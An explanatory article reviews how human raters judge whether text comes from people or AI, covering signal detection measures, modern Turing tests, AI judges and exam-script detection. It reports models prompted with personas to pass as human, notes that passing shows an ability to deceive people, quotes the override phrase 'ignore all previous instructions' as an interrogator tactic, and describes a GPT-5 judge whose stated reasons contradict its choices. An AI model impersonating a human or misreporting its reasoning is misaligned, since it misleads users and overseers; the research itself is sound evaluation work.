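# Evaluating AI when human raters cannot tell its output from human work

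## What these evaluations measure and what "cannot tell" means

Researchers often evaluate an AI system by asking people to judge its output. In the best-known version, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to work out which of them is a machine. In newer versions, people judge whether a person or a program wrote a news story, which of two answers to a question is better, or whether an AI system's work matches a professional's. These judges are generally called raters, though some evaluations call them interrogators, voters or graders. Their opinions became the usual standard for machine-written text because nobody had a good automatic measure of writing quality, as Clark, August and colleagues explained in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021).

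These evaluations depend on raters noticing differences. As language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) improved, raters in many studies stopped noticing them, and papers began to report that people "cannot tell". This can mean that people cannot tell who made a text or that they cannot tell whether it is any good. A study that reports it may have shown that raters lack the ability, or may have been too small to detect it.

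### Three designs

In a source test, the rater says who made the output. In Clark and colleagues' study, for instance, a rater might read a recipe of about 100 words and place it on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The rating did not cover whether the dish was worth cooking.

In a preference test, raters choose the better output and are not asked where it came from. The test is usually a blind pairwise comparison, where the rater sees two unlabelled outputs for the same task and picks one or calls a tie. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) used a version without ties in Sweden. Licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read letters to a newspaper's advice column and chose which of two replies to each letter they preferred. One reply was by the column's experts and the other by a chatbot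 that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Other evaluations use a text as evidence about its author. An admissions reader reads a personal statement to learn about the applicant, and a lecturer marks an essay to find out what the student understands. AI can ruin this kind of evaluation even when the reader judges quality correctly, since a lecturer may rightly see that an essay is excellent and still learn nothing about the student. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates four steps between reading such a text and accusing somebody: establishing that the text resembles machine output, that a model produced it, that a particular student used that model, and that this use broke a rule. Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not supply, since a person can write prose that resembles a model's, and a course can allow the tool that the student used.

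### Telling who made it and telling how good it is

Source discrimination is the ability to tell whether a person or an AI system made an output. Quality discrimination is the ability to tell which of two outputs is better, or whether an output is correct. Raters can do no better than chance at identifying the source and still firmly prefer one output over another.

For example, 43 Swedish clinicians judged 104 pairs of replies and named the source correctly 45% of the time, which does not differ significantly from guessing (p = .27). Yet without knowing the source, they rated the chatbot's replies higher for emotional and motivational empathy and preferred them overall, though the difference in scientific quality was not significant. Beliefs about authorship also strongly influenced their preferences. They preferred the reply they thought was the expert's about 94% of the time, regardless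 of who wrote it.

The study is small because Franke Föyen and colleagues, who had planned for at least 64 clinicians, stopped early for lack of time and money. Their model of overall preference gives the AI an advantage of about 7 on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of roughly a thousand. An estimate that extreme probably reflects the shortage of data more than a strong preference for the AI's advice. The empathy ratings, with odds ratios around 1.8, are easier to believe.

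A stable preference also shows only that raters respond to some difference between the texts. That difference, such as length or warmth of tone, might have little to do with whether the advice would help. Testing whether raters can discriminate quality in the full sense requires a standard outside their own taste.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The percentage of correct answers depends both on how well a rater can tell AI text from human text and on which answer the rater tends to give. A rater who calls everything human gets every human text right and every AI text wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, provides separate measures of the rater's ability and this tendency.

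Treat AI text as the thing to detect. A hit is an AI text that the rater calls AI, and a false alarm is a human text that the rater calls AI. Now suppose that every text gives the rater some impression of artificiality, and that these impressions form two bell curves, one for human texts and one for AI texts. The rater answers "AI" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold, the criterion. A suspicious rater sets it low and gets more hits along with more false alarms. The threshold has no effect on how far apart the curves lie, and that distance, in standard deviations, is the rater's sensitivity:

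d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion falls. A d′ of zero means that raters performed at chance. For comparison, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports an average d′ of 1.30 for listeners distinguishing human voices from generic AI ones.

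*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for text. The researchers had three chatbots, in their April 2026 consumer versions, each write a new abstract for each of 15 published urology studies, working from the body of the paper. Eight urologists then read all 60 abstracts, including the originals, guessed the source of each and rated its quality out of five. The d′ values below are derived from the paper's reported percentages.

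| Who wrote the abstract | Share that raters called AI | d′ against human abstracts | Mean quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 37.6% | – | 3.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 | 3.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 | 3.21 |

Over all three models, the urologists labelled 49.3% of AI abstracts and 37.6% of human abstracts as AI, which gives a pooled d′ of about 0.30. Their ability to tell the two apart was therefore weak but above zero, which the 49.3% alone would not show, and they leaned towards answering "human". The last column shows that quality and detectability were only loosely related, since raters spotted Gemini's abstracts more often than Claude's but gave the two almost the same marks. These numbers are uncertain because there were only eight raters. Leaving out a single urologist changed which models differed significantly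 from the human authors, and the raters agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

In a forced-choice test, the rater sees one human and one AI output and must say which is which, so a general tendency to answer "human" cannot affect the result. Raters may still tend to pick whichever text comes first, so experimenters vary the order to cancel that bias. Pairs are also easier to judge than single texts. An unbiased rater with a d′ of 1 gets about 69% right on single texts and about 76% on pairs, so percentages from the two formats are not comparable.

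A group can average near chance while some of its members do much better. Readers who write with language models every day, for example, identify AI non-fiction with high accuracy, according to research that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises. Unusually, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) checked for such individuals by computing a separate d′ for each participant.

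### The most that any judge could do

Even a perfect judge can learn only so much from one text. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from human writers or the AI, and each source has its own probability distribution over all possible texts. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text can come from both sources.

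With equal odds, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of human texts that the judge correctly leaves alone, which comes to 1/2 plus half the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Calling a text "AI" amounts to placing it in a certain set, so that gap can never exceed TV, a bound that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) sets out for detection software and that holds for people too. Therefore:

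accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Schnell derives the same limit from the judge's errors. The best possible judge always names the likelier source, so it is wrong only when the less likely source produced the text. Its probability of error is half the overlap between the two sources' probability distributions, and no judge can remove that overlap.

For example, suppose 30% of people's answers to a question contain a typo, compared with 10% of the AI's answers, and the answers match in every other respect. TV is then 0.20, and no rater can exceed 60% accuracy. The rule "typo means human, no typo means AI" reaches 60% because it is right about 30% of the human answers and 90% of the AI answers. A rater who ignores spelling scores 50% on the same answers.

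In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) call that rater's problem a readout failure, meaning that the outputs hold information about their source but the rater does not use it. If the AI made typos at the human rate, TV would drop to zero and every judge would have to guess. That would be an encoding failure, where the outputs hold no information about who made them. Either failure can produce a score of 50%, and Zhao and colleagues built an experiment to measure the two separately. An encoding failure is a property of the AI's output and would hold for any judge, but a readout failure depends mostly on the rater, so a better rater or a piece of software might succeed on the same texts.

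Much of the failure in ordinary source tests seems to come from readers not making use of differences that are present in the texts. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked which was the human one. About half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1% over the session, against 55.4% for those who got no feedback. Both groups read texts from the same pool, so the differences behind the extra ten points must have been available to the untrained readers too. Those readers were misled by their assumption that awkward prose came from a machine. Their odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when they found the human passage easier to read than the machine's. A few were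 consistently wrong, probably because they had noticed a real difference but attributed it to the wrong source.

A preference for the AI's or the human's replies also implies that TV is above zero. If raters pick the AI's reply in 60% of pairs, someone who guesses that the preferred reply is the AI's will be right 60% of the time. The Swedish clinicians did the reverse and attributed the reply they liked to the expert.

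The ceiling applies only when the judge sees a single item. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the judge sees more independent samples from one source. In the typo example, a judge who gets twenty answers from the same unknown source and says "human" on finding four or more typos is right about 88% of the time. Asking questions also helps because, as Schnell points out, an interrogator can change the two distributions by choosing questions to which people and machines respond differently. The reader of a finished essay can't do this.

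A child in an exam, a novelist on the fifteenth revision and a scientist working in a second language write differently, and a model's output changes with its version and instructions. A finding that raters cannot tell AI output from human work is therefore always about particular writers and a particular model.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose raters get 54 of 100 forced choices right. A standard test against guessing gives a p-value near 0.5, which is far from significant. That result doesn't justify writing that people cannot distinguish the two sources, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to about 64%. The data are consistent with pure guessing and also with raters who are right 60% of the time.

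The same percentage can support the opposite headline. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had judges decide which of two opinion pieces a human had written, and they chose one group's pieces 54.13% of the time. With 1,999 choices, the p-value was 0.0002. (It was not a true source test. All 21 writers had used a chatbot, and the groups differed only in whether the experimenter had warned them about AI detection. The p-value also treats 1,999 choices by 251 judges as independent, which overstates the evidence.)

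To show that people cannot tell AI output from human work, a study must fix a margin in advance, say five percentage points either side of chance, and then reject both the hypothesis that accuracy is 45% or lower and the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. Statisticians call this two one-sided tests. If true accuracy is exactly 50% and each test runs at the 5% level, a study needs about 860 independent judgments for an 80% chance of rejecting both hypotheses. Fifty answers from one rater, or from fifty raters on one text, are not fully independent, so they carry less information than fifty answers that each come from a different rater judging a different text.

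In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people, found no significant difference between the source ratings of human and machine text (p = .38), and concluded that people cannot tell them apart. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the human ones were shown in proportion, only about 46 judgments were of human text, so even a study this large could easily miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The imbalance also makes it harder to interpret their finding that people who know more about fake news judge sources better, because anyone inclined to answer "machine" would score well. Their use of separate scales for source and truthfulness is worth copying, because it let raters call a story both machine-written and accurate.

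### How well people do

The study by Clark and colleagues is old, but it set the pattern for later ones. They recruited 780 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each person five stories, news articles or recipes. Raters named the source correctly 57.9% of the time when tested on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 49.9% of the time when tested on its successor, GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure comes from 1,950 judgments, enough to be good evidence of near-chance performance even though each rater contributed five of them. Raters answered "human" about two thirds of the time. They mostly cited spelling, grammar and style, and used the same features to support opposite answers.

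Clark and colleagues then tried three short trainings on 1,170 new raters. Accuracy was 52% with written instructions, 53% with side-by-side comparisons and 55% with practice examples and explanations. Only the last was a significant gain. They advised researchers to stop asking how human a text seems and ask instead whether it is useful to someone. The Czech experiment suggests that the trainings were too short or too prescriptive about what to look for, though it also used pairs, which are easier to judge.

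*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, April 2026) is a systematic review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 raters in total, reported that people could not reliably detect AI content. Six reported that they could, and seven took no clear position. Only 2 of 24 accuracy estimates for text had a confidence interval entirely above 50%, compared with all 3 estimates for voices.

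In one of the two text results, Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written short narratives 66% of the time. In the other, a study of conversations with 21 participants, accuracy was 85% when people knew beforehand that they might be talking to a chatbot and 52% when they did not. The sample is tiny, but the large gap suggests that a source test can overstate how often people notice AI in ordinary life, because it alerts every rater to the possibility of AI.

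Ramos also looked separately at texts that readers use to judge the writer, such as personal statements, student essays and scientific manuscripts. Accuracy on these texts averaged 58%, weighted by sample size, and in several of the studies readers rated the AI documents higher than the human ones. This is a problem for admissions offices, whose readers may favor AI-written statements without knowing that AI wrote them.

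The review has limits, some of which Ramos states. It searched only Scopus, which covers preprints and fast-moving computer science poorly, and screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records. The studies were too different to pool, and many were very small. They also do not all measure the same thing. The lowest figure in the review, 28% for teachers judging translations, appears to be the share of machine translations alone that they identified correctly. A tendency to answer "human" could produce that figure even if the teachers were no worse at telling machine translations from human ones.

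Ramos computed the confidence intervals from the number of raters, not the number of judgments. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two raters, the interval is so wide that it includes 50%, so this result is one of the 22 text estimates that are not clearly above chance. The count of 2 in 24 therefore shows how little firm evidence there is that ordinary readers can detect AI text, but it is much weaker evidence that they can't.

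## The three-party Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. The ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" were too loose to settle the question, and he thought it absurd to decide it by opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's written questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part, and he offered success in this game as a criterion for thinking.

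Turing was at first content with chess as a test of machine intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) attributes Turing's switch to conversation to two of his critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, who dismissed chess as rule-following and demanded mastery of language.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Later researchers adopted the five minutes as a time limit, and some also took 70% as the pass mark.

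### Five minutes with a person and a model

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025) describes the best-known modern version. An interrogator holds two text conversations at once on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and after at most five minutes decides which one is the person. This is harder for the machine than the two-party version, where the interrogator talks to one partner at a time and can judge all of them to be human.

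The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each played eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness. That produced 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages in a little over four minutes.

Every language model got a prompt containing the rules, a description of the interface, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. A longer version added the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two models they paired with it after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could recognize a weak chatbot as a machine. The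 table shows how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

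Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at telling it from a human. They cite ELIZA as evidence that the game could have exposed a failure, but interrogators' success against ELIZA only shows that they notice a large difference. Undergraduates judged LLaMa to be the human in 45% of 108 games. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so their true rate of spotting the model could be as high as 64%. Prolific workers picked LLaMa over the actual human as the person significantly more often than not. The overall figure of 56% averages these two groups, which behaved differently, so it is weak evidence that anybody found LLaMa indistinguishable from a person.

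### Why 73% is a kind of discrimination

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games (73%). If its conversations had held no trace of their source, they would have picked it about half the time. They told the two witnesses apart as consistently as a judge who is right 73% of the time, but labeled them the wrong way round. This is a readout failure, in which the interrogators responded to a real difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. It can't be an encoding failure, in which the output contains no information about its source.

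Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their mental pictures of how people and AI behave, and that a machine can fit the picture of people better than a real person does. People also differ in how well they fit it. If two humans competed as witnesses, one might regularly win, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human.

This is a good defence of GPT-4.5 as an impostor, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that people and the model are indistinguishable. It also suggests an obvious control that the experiment lacks, which is to give the human witnesses the persona prompt too. Jones and Bergen concede that these witnesses might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. The control would show how much of the 73% is due to the persona rather than the model.

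The interrogators' methods help to explain the result. In 61% of games they made small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited the style of the language (27%) or the flow of the exchange (23%), for example a typo or a witness who kept avoiding questions. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

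Interrogators rarely used the most successful approaches, which were typing nonsense and trying a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. The interrogators who used them may simply have been more skilful, though. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked badly, perhaps because models train on a lot of writing about both. Verdicts were also more accurate when they were based on how a witness handled questions or on something the witness did not know, so a model has to hide much of its knowledge to pass as human.

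A further study with 205 Prolific workers extended the games to 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of 150 games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% does not show that longer questioning helps, because the model also changed. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison. Its rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games, but samples of this size could easily produce that difference by chance. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.05.

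### A stricter test with the opposite result

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, argue that earlier tests had strayed from Turing's instructions. They point out that his 70% figure was a forecast and that he never made five minutes a rule of the game. His standard was whether interrogators are wrong as often in the game with a machine as in the game with a man and a woman, so Temtsin and colleagues ran both games, 37 times each, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators sat in front of two laptops, talked for as long as they liked, and then stuck a note on each laptop to say who was behind it.

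In the original game, 16 of 37 interrogators (43%) identified the man and the woman correctly, which is consistent with guessing. In the other game, 36 of 37 identified the machine, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Even with so few games, the 95% interval for that rate starts at about 86%.

Time is the obvious explanation, but the data from Temtsin and colleagues can't establish that the usual time limit changes the outcome. Interrogators spent 14 minutes on the average game against the machine, and only 4 of the 74 games of either kind ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that the usual limit stops interrogators from probing as far as they would like. Game length did not predict whether the verdict was right, but interrogators gave only one wrong verdict in games against the machine, so there was almost no variation to predict. Interrogators still picked the wrong witness in Jones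 and Bergen's longer games, which lasted about as long as these, at 15 minutes.

The instructions look like a better explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to act as a Canterbury student who answers formally in no more than two sentences, seldom asks questions and often makes grammatical errors. Many people expect formal prose from a chatbot, and the persona that worked in San Diego wrote informally. The prompt also asked the model to wait before replying, which a language model cannot do by itself. Jones and Bergen used software that delayed each message according to its length. Unless something similar delayed GPT-4-Turbo's replies, their speed alone could have exposed it.

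GPT-4o without a persona fooled interrogators in only 21% of games in San Diego, so it is not very surprising that a related model with an unhelpful prompt failed almost completely. The setting may have mattered too, since students in a supervised room probably paid more attention than online workers. The two experiments used different models, prompts and groups of judges, so their results don't really contradict each other.

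### How much there was to notice

To measure encoding and readout separately, Zhao and colleagues used short written answers instead of live conversation. The questions came from the Strange Stories test, in which a reader explains why a character in a brief scene lied, joked or misunderstood. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered the same eight questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could use mistakes to tell human and machine answers apart. They then paired human answers with answers from GPT-4 (119 pairs) and GPT-5 (120 pairs).

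Each of 3,824 people then judged a single pair. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same tasks, each on pairs that contained answers from its own model generation.

To measure how detectable the differences were, the researchers scored each answer on twelve features, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and conversational tone. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the differences within each pair. It separated human from GPT-4 answers with 98.3% accuracy and human from GPT-5 answers with 92.5%. The human judges were far less accurate. The table gives sensitivity (d′), with approximate percentages of correct answers in brackets.

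| Judge | Find the AI (GPT-4) | Find the human (GPT-4) | Find the AI (GPT-5) | Find the human (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (29%) | – | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The percentages are Φ(d′/2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The usual formula for judgments on pairs divides d′ by √2. Zhao and colleagues omitted that step, so their d′ values are larger than conventional ones. Their method also understates the best scores. They calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only four judgments in each order of presentation, and their correction for perfect scores caps it at about 2.56. A flawless judge would therefore appear in the table as 90%, and GPT-5's real accuracy was probably nearer 90% than 85%.

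Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points and people's fell by 10 to 16. The clearest sign that the problem lay in how people read the answers is that their accuracy depended on which answer they were looking for. They got about 65% right when looking for GPT-5's answer and 55% when looking for the human's. Each pair had one human and one AI answer, so finding one also identified the other, and everyone drew on the same pool of pairs, so the texts can't explain the gap.

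Zhao and colleagues also modelled which features drove people's choices. Against GPT-4, people treated the longer answer as the AI's, which was a good rule because GPT-4 wrote longer answers. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos. People made little use of these differences and still gave weight to length, a cue they seem to have learned from older chatbots. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding GPT-5's answers and relied more on punctuation and typos, but they had no such advantage when asked to find the human. In Jones and Bergen's games, experience with chatbots made no consistent difference.

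The experiment does not carry over directly to a Turing test. The answers were short, the judges could not ask questions, and nobody had told the models to imitate a person. A persona prompt that adds typos and loosens the punctuation would change the features that gave GPT-5 away. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled pairs, while the judges got one pair and no feedback. The Czech experiment showed that feedback alone can make readers much better at telling AI text from human text.

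The twelve features came from cues that the human and AI judges said they had used. Other features might separate the sources even better, so 92.5% is a poor measure of everything the texts contain. The drop from 98.3% also shows convergence on these features only. These limits do not change the main result, which is that most of the information that would have identified GPT-5's answers was available in plain features such as punctuation, and people did not use it.

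### What a pass shows

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen interprets the test as increasingly measuring humanlikeness. The persona results support him. A description of a shy young person doubled GPT-4.5's success without making it more capable, and interrogators chose GPT-4o about as often as a program from the 1960s, a tie that a test of intelligence should not produce. Bergen also says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that requires.

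Jones and Bergen argue that passing the test takes more than a trick. A model might fail for superficial reasons, they say, but to win half of its games it must seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. That is true, and it is why ELIZA loses. But seeming more human than a stranger in a few minutes of small talk is a narrow achievement when so few interrogators ask anything difficult.

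Zhao and colleagues think a pass may reveal more about the judge than about the machine. This fits with Bergen's view. If "humanlike" means close to what interrogators expect of a human, the result depends on their expectations, which can be out of date. A model that passes this year could fail next year once people have learned to recognize its style.

Gonçalves reads Turing's 1950 paper as a thought experiment about what digital computers could become. He blames later practical contests on Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's creator, who presented his scripted program as a form of Turing's test. On this reading, complaints that the test rewards trickery or makes a poor benchmark target Weizenbaum's version. Turing knew that people readily see a mind in a machine, and had written in 1948 that playing chess against one gives a feeling of facing something alive. He still wanted ordinary interrogators,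 partly because he expected experts to dismiss the apparent intelligence of any machine whose workings they understood.

Language models now pass the test, and Gonçalves argues that this shows two things: that learning systems improve in characteristic ways once data and computing power cross certain thresholds, as Turing had conjectured, and that a machine can master human language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He doubts that anyone would have said beforehand that using language takes no intelligence.

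These findings are important, but the Turing test contributed little to them. GPT-4.5 had the same training and the same command of English when it scored 36% as when it scored 73%. Gonçalves's history also raises a problem for the recent passes, because he maintains that Turing excluded machines engineered specifically to pass. He quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing called steering a machine's education towards a planned result "a gross form of cheating". A persona chosen from five candidates because it fooled the most people looks a lot like what Turing wanted to rule out. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that further training could build the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. Their reply addresses the objection that the model did not really do the imitating, but not Turing's worry about coaching, which would also apply to the special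 training.

Passing the three-party Turing test is good evidence that a model can deceive people in a short conversation, which matters for fraud whether or not it shows intelligence. It adds little to what other tests already show about whether machines think.

### Proposed successors

One remedy for weak human judges is to use AI judges, as Zhao and colleagues did. GPT-5 was far better than people at telling human answers from GPT-5 answers. But GPT-4 did much worse than guessing when asked to find the human, because it picked long answers whether it was asked to find the human or the AI.

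It is also hard to check an AI judge by reading its explanations. The researchers compared the cues each judge cited with the cues that predicted its choices, on a scale from −1 (all reversed) to 1 (full agreement). GPT-5 scored 0.30. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of AI in its explanations but treated detail as a sign of a human in its choices. Human judges were less accurate but described their own methods better. An AI judge's choices also don't show whether a person would be fooled, which was Turing's question.

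In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) instead put 17 people and 19 AI agents, which ran on four small open models, into anonymous chat rooms of four. After three minutes of conversation, every participant, human or AI, had to say which of the others were human. People were 72.1% accurate and the AI agents 46.9%.

The 72.1% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Di Maio and colleagues compare it with the 12.5% chance of guessing a whole room correctly, but they also report that people identified 65.8% of the humans and that only half of the guests they labeled human were human. If all three figures describe judgments of individual guests, people labeled machines as human as often as they correctly identified humans. Counting the humans they missed, they made as many errors as there were humans, the same number a guest would make by calling everyone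 a machine. On the same assumption, the human judges had a d′ of about 1.1, which indicates a real ability to tell humans from machines that the accuracy figure can't show.

The machines were also easy to identify. People's messages averaged 5.3 words, while the machines wrote messages more than three times as long and made about half as many spelling mistakes. The format is still useful because it tests whether people notice a machine in a group chat, where it can stay quiet while others talk. These models instead sent most of the messages.

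*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker et al., 2026) defines a test without humans for any two agents, A and B. B talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or A imitating B, and must say which it is. A passes if B is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin. There is no lower limit on how often B must be right, so A also passes if B reliably mistakes it for another copy of B, just as GPT-4.5 passed with 73%.

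The researchers ran 2,160 such conversations among nine language models that were current in April 2026. They scored each model on how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. Although the test has no fixed questions, these scores, combined with those from a variant described below, ranked the models in the same order as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking based on conventional benchmarks, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Models that were good at fooling others were not always good at judging. GPT-5.4 fooled its judges about 91% of the time but was right in only 55% of its own judgments.

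An agent can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to ability. If every copy of B knows a secret password, B can ask for it and expose any outsider. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore added a variant in which A may question a copy of B before the test. With this change, Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of Claude Opus 4.6 went from easy to spot to essentially undetectable. Some other imitations got worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated quirks of the copy it had questioned.

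Of the conversations the researchers could classify, 88.5% included questions about identity or style, and 62.6% included questions about science, logic or facts. When the researchers told judges to ignore style and identity, most of the results they rechecked held up, but several changed when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. The ranking therefore reflects some mixture of capability and familiarity with other models' mannerisms.

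A model that replaces a human judge may also be too weak to spot an imitation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified Gemini's imitation of itself 40% of the time after one turn and 90% of the time after three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, missed Gemini's imitation of itself almost every time, regardless of the number of turns.

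## Authorship judgments in universities and the use of AI-text detectors

Lecturers mark essays and take-home exams on the assumption that the student wrote them. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading in England tested whether markers would notice when a student had not. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how they submitted 63 exam scripts by GPT-4 to five undergraduate psychology modules, using accounts for 33 invented students. Real students submitted another 1,134 scripts. Students took the exams at home, and each exam asked for either four short answers or a 1,500-word essay. The researchers submitted GPT-4's answers almost unchanged. The markers did not know about the test, but they had standard guidance to look out for answers that seemed too good to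 be true, strayed from the course or cited irrelevant sources.

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 AI scripts (6%), and only two of the flags mentioned AI. The other AI scripts earned marks a little over five percentage points higher than the students' on average, which is about half the width of a British degree class. Only 16% of student scripts scored above the AI's median mark on the same module. In a final-year module the AI did worse than most students, but the researchers submitted only three essays for that module.

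Flagging a script in this system means accusing a student, and *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, suggests that markers who suspect AI may hold back because a suspicion is hard to verify. The 6% therefore measures how often the university's procedures caught AI work, and it probably understates how often markers noticed something odd. Scarfe and colleagues also do not report how many real scripts markers flagged, so the false alarm rate is unknown and the markers' d′ cannot be calculated.

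Later studies asked raters directly whether a text was written by AI. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, assessors read essay-style answers by medical students and by Microsoft's Copilot. They labelled 9 of 20 AI answers (45%) and 21 of 48 student answers (44%) as AI, so they were practically unable to tell the two apart. On most questions the AI answers scored at least as high as the students'. Ramos lists a study in which 60 trainee teachers correctly identified the source of essays in the style of 17-year-old pupils 49.9% of the time.

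Admissions officers at an American master's programme in public policy did better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had five of them rate up to 100 application essays each, on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". An officer would rate a random AI essay as more suspicious than a random human essay about 70% of the time. No applicant had confirmed using AI, so the researchers treated the verdicts of GPTZero, a commercial detector, as the truth, which means the 70% measures how well the officers agreed with the software.

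### What a good essay no longer shows

A high mark is evidence of ability only because able students are more likely to earn one. Suppose 60% of able students and 10% of weak students write an excellent essay. An able student is then six times as likely as a weak one to hand in an excellent essay. Now suppose half of each group hand in an AI essay instead, and 80% of those are excellent. Excellent essays now come from 70% of able students and 45% of weak students, so the ratio falls from 6 to about 1.6, even though the marker has marked every essay correctly.

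In *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Topaz and Bahl (2026) analysed the published scores of the 59 students who finished an economics course at Brown University. The students averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final. The drop alone proves little, because the final may have been harder and students do worse under pressure. The correlation between the two scores is more informative. It was 0.06, so a student's midterm score was almost no help in predicting their final score. Two earlier bodies of research, from before chatbots were widely available, found correlations of 0.58 and 0.59 between supervised and unsupervised scores.

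Topaz and Bahl simulated classes affected by various innocent factors, such as anxiety and a harder final. Those classes almost never resembled the real one as long as both exams measured the same proficiency. But a final on substantially different material would also have removed the link between midterm and final scores, and the scores can't show which happened or who cheated. The professor's other evidence was that many midterm papers proved one result by the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when he gave it the questions.

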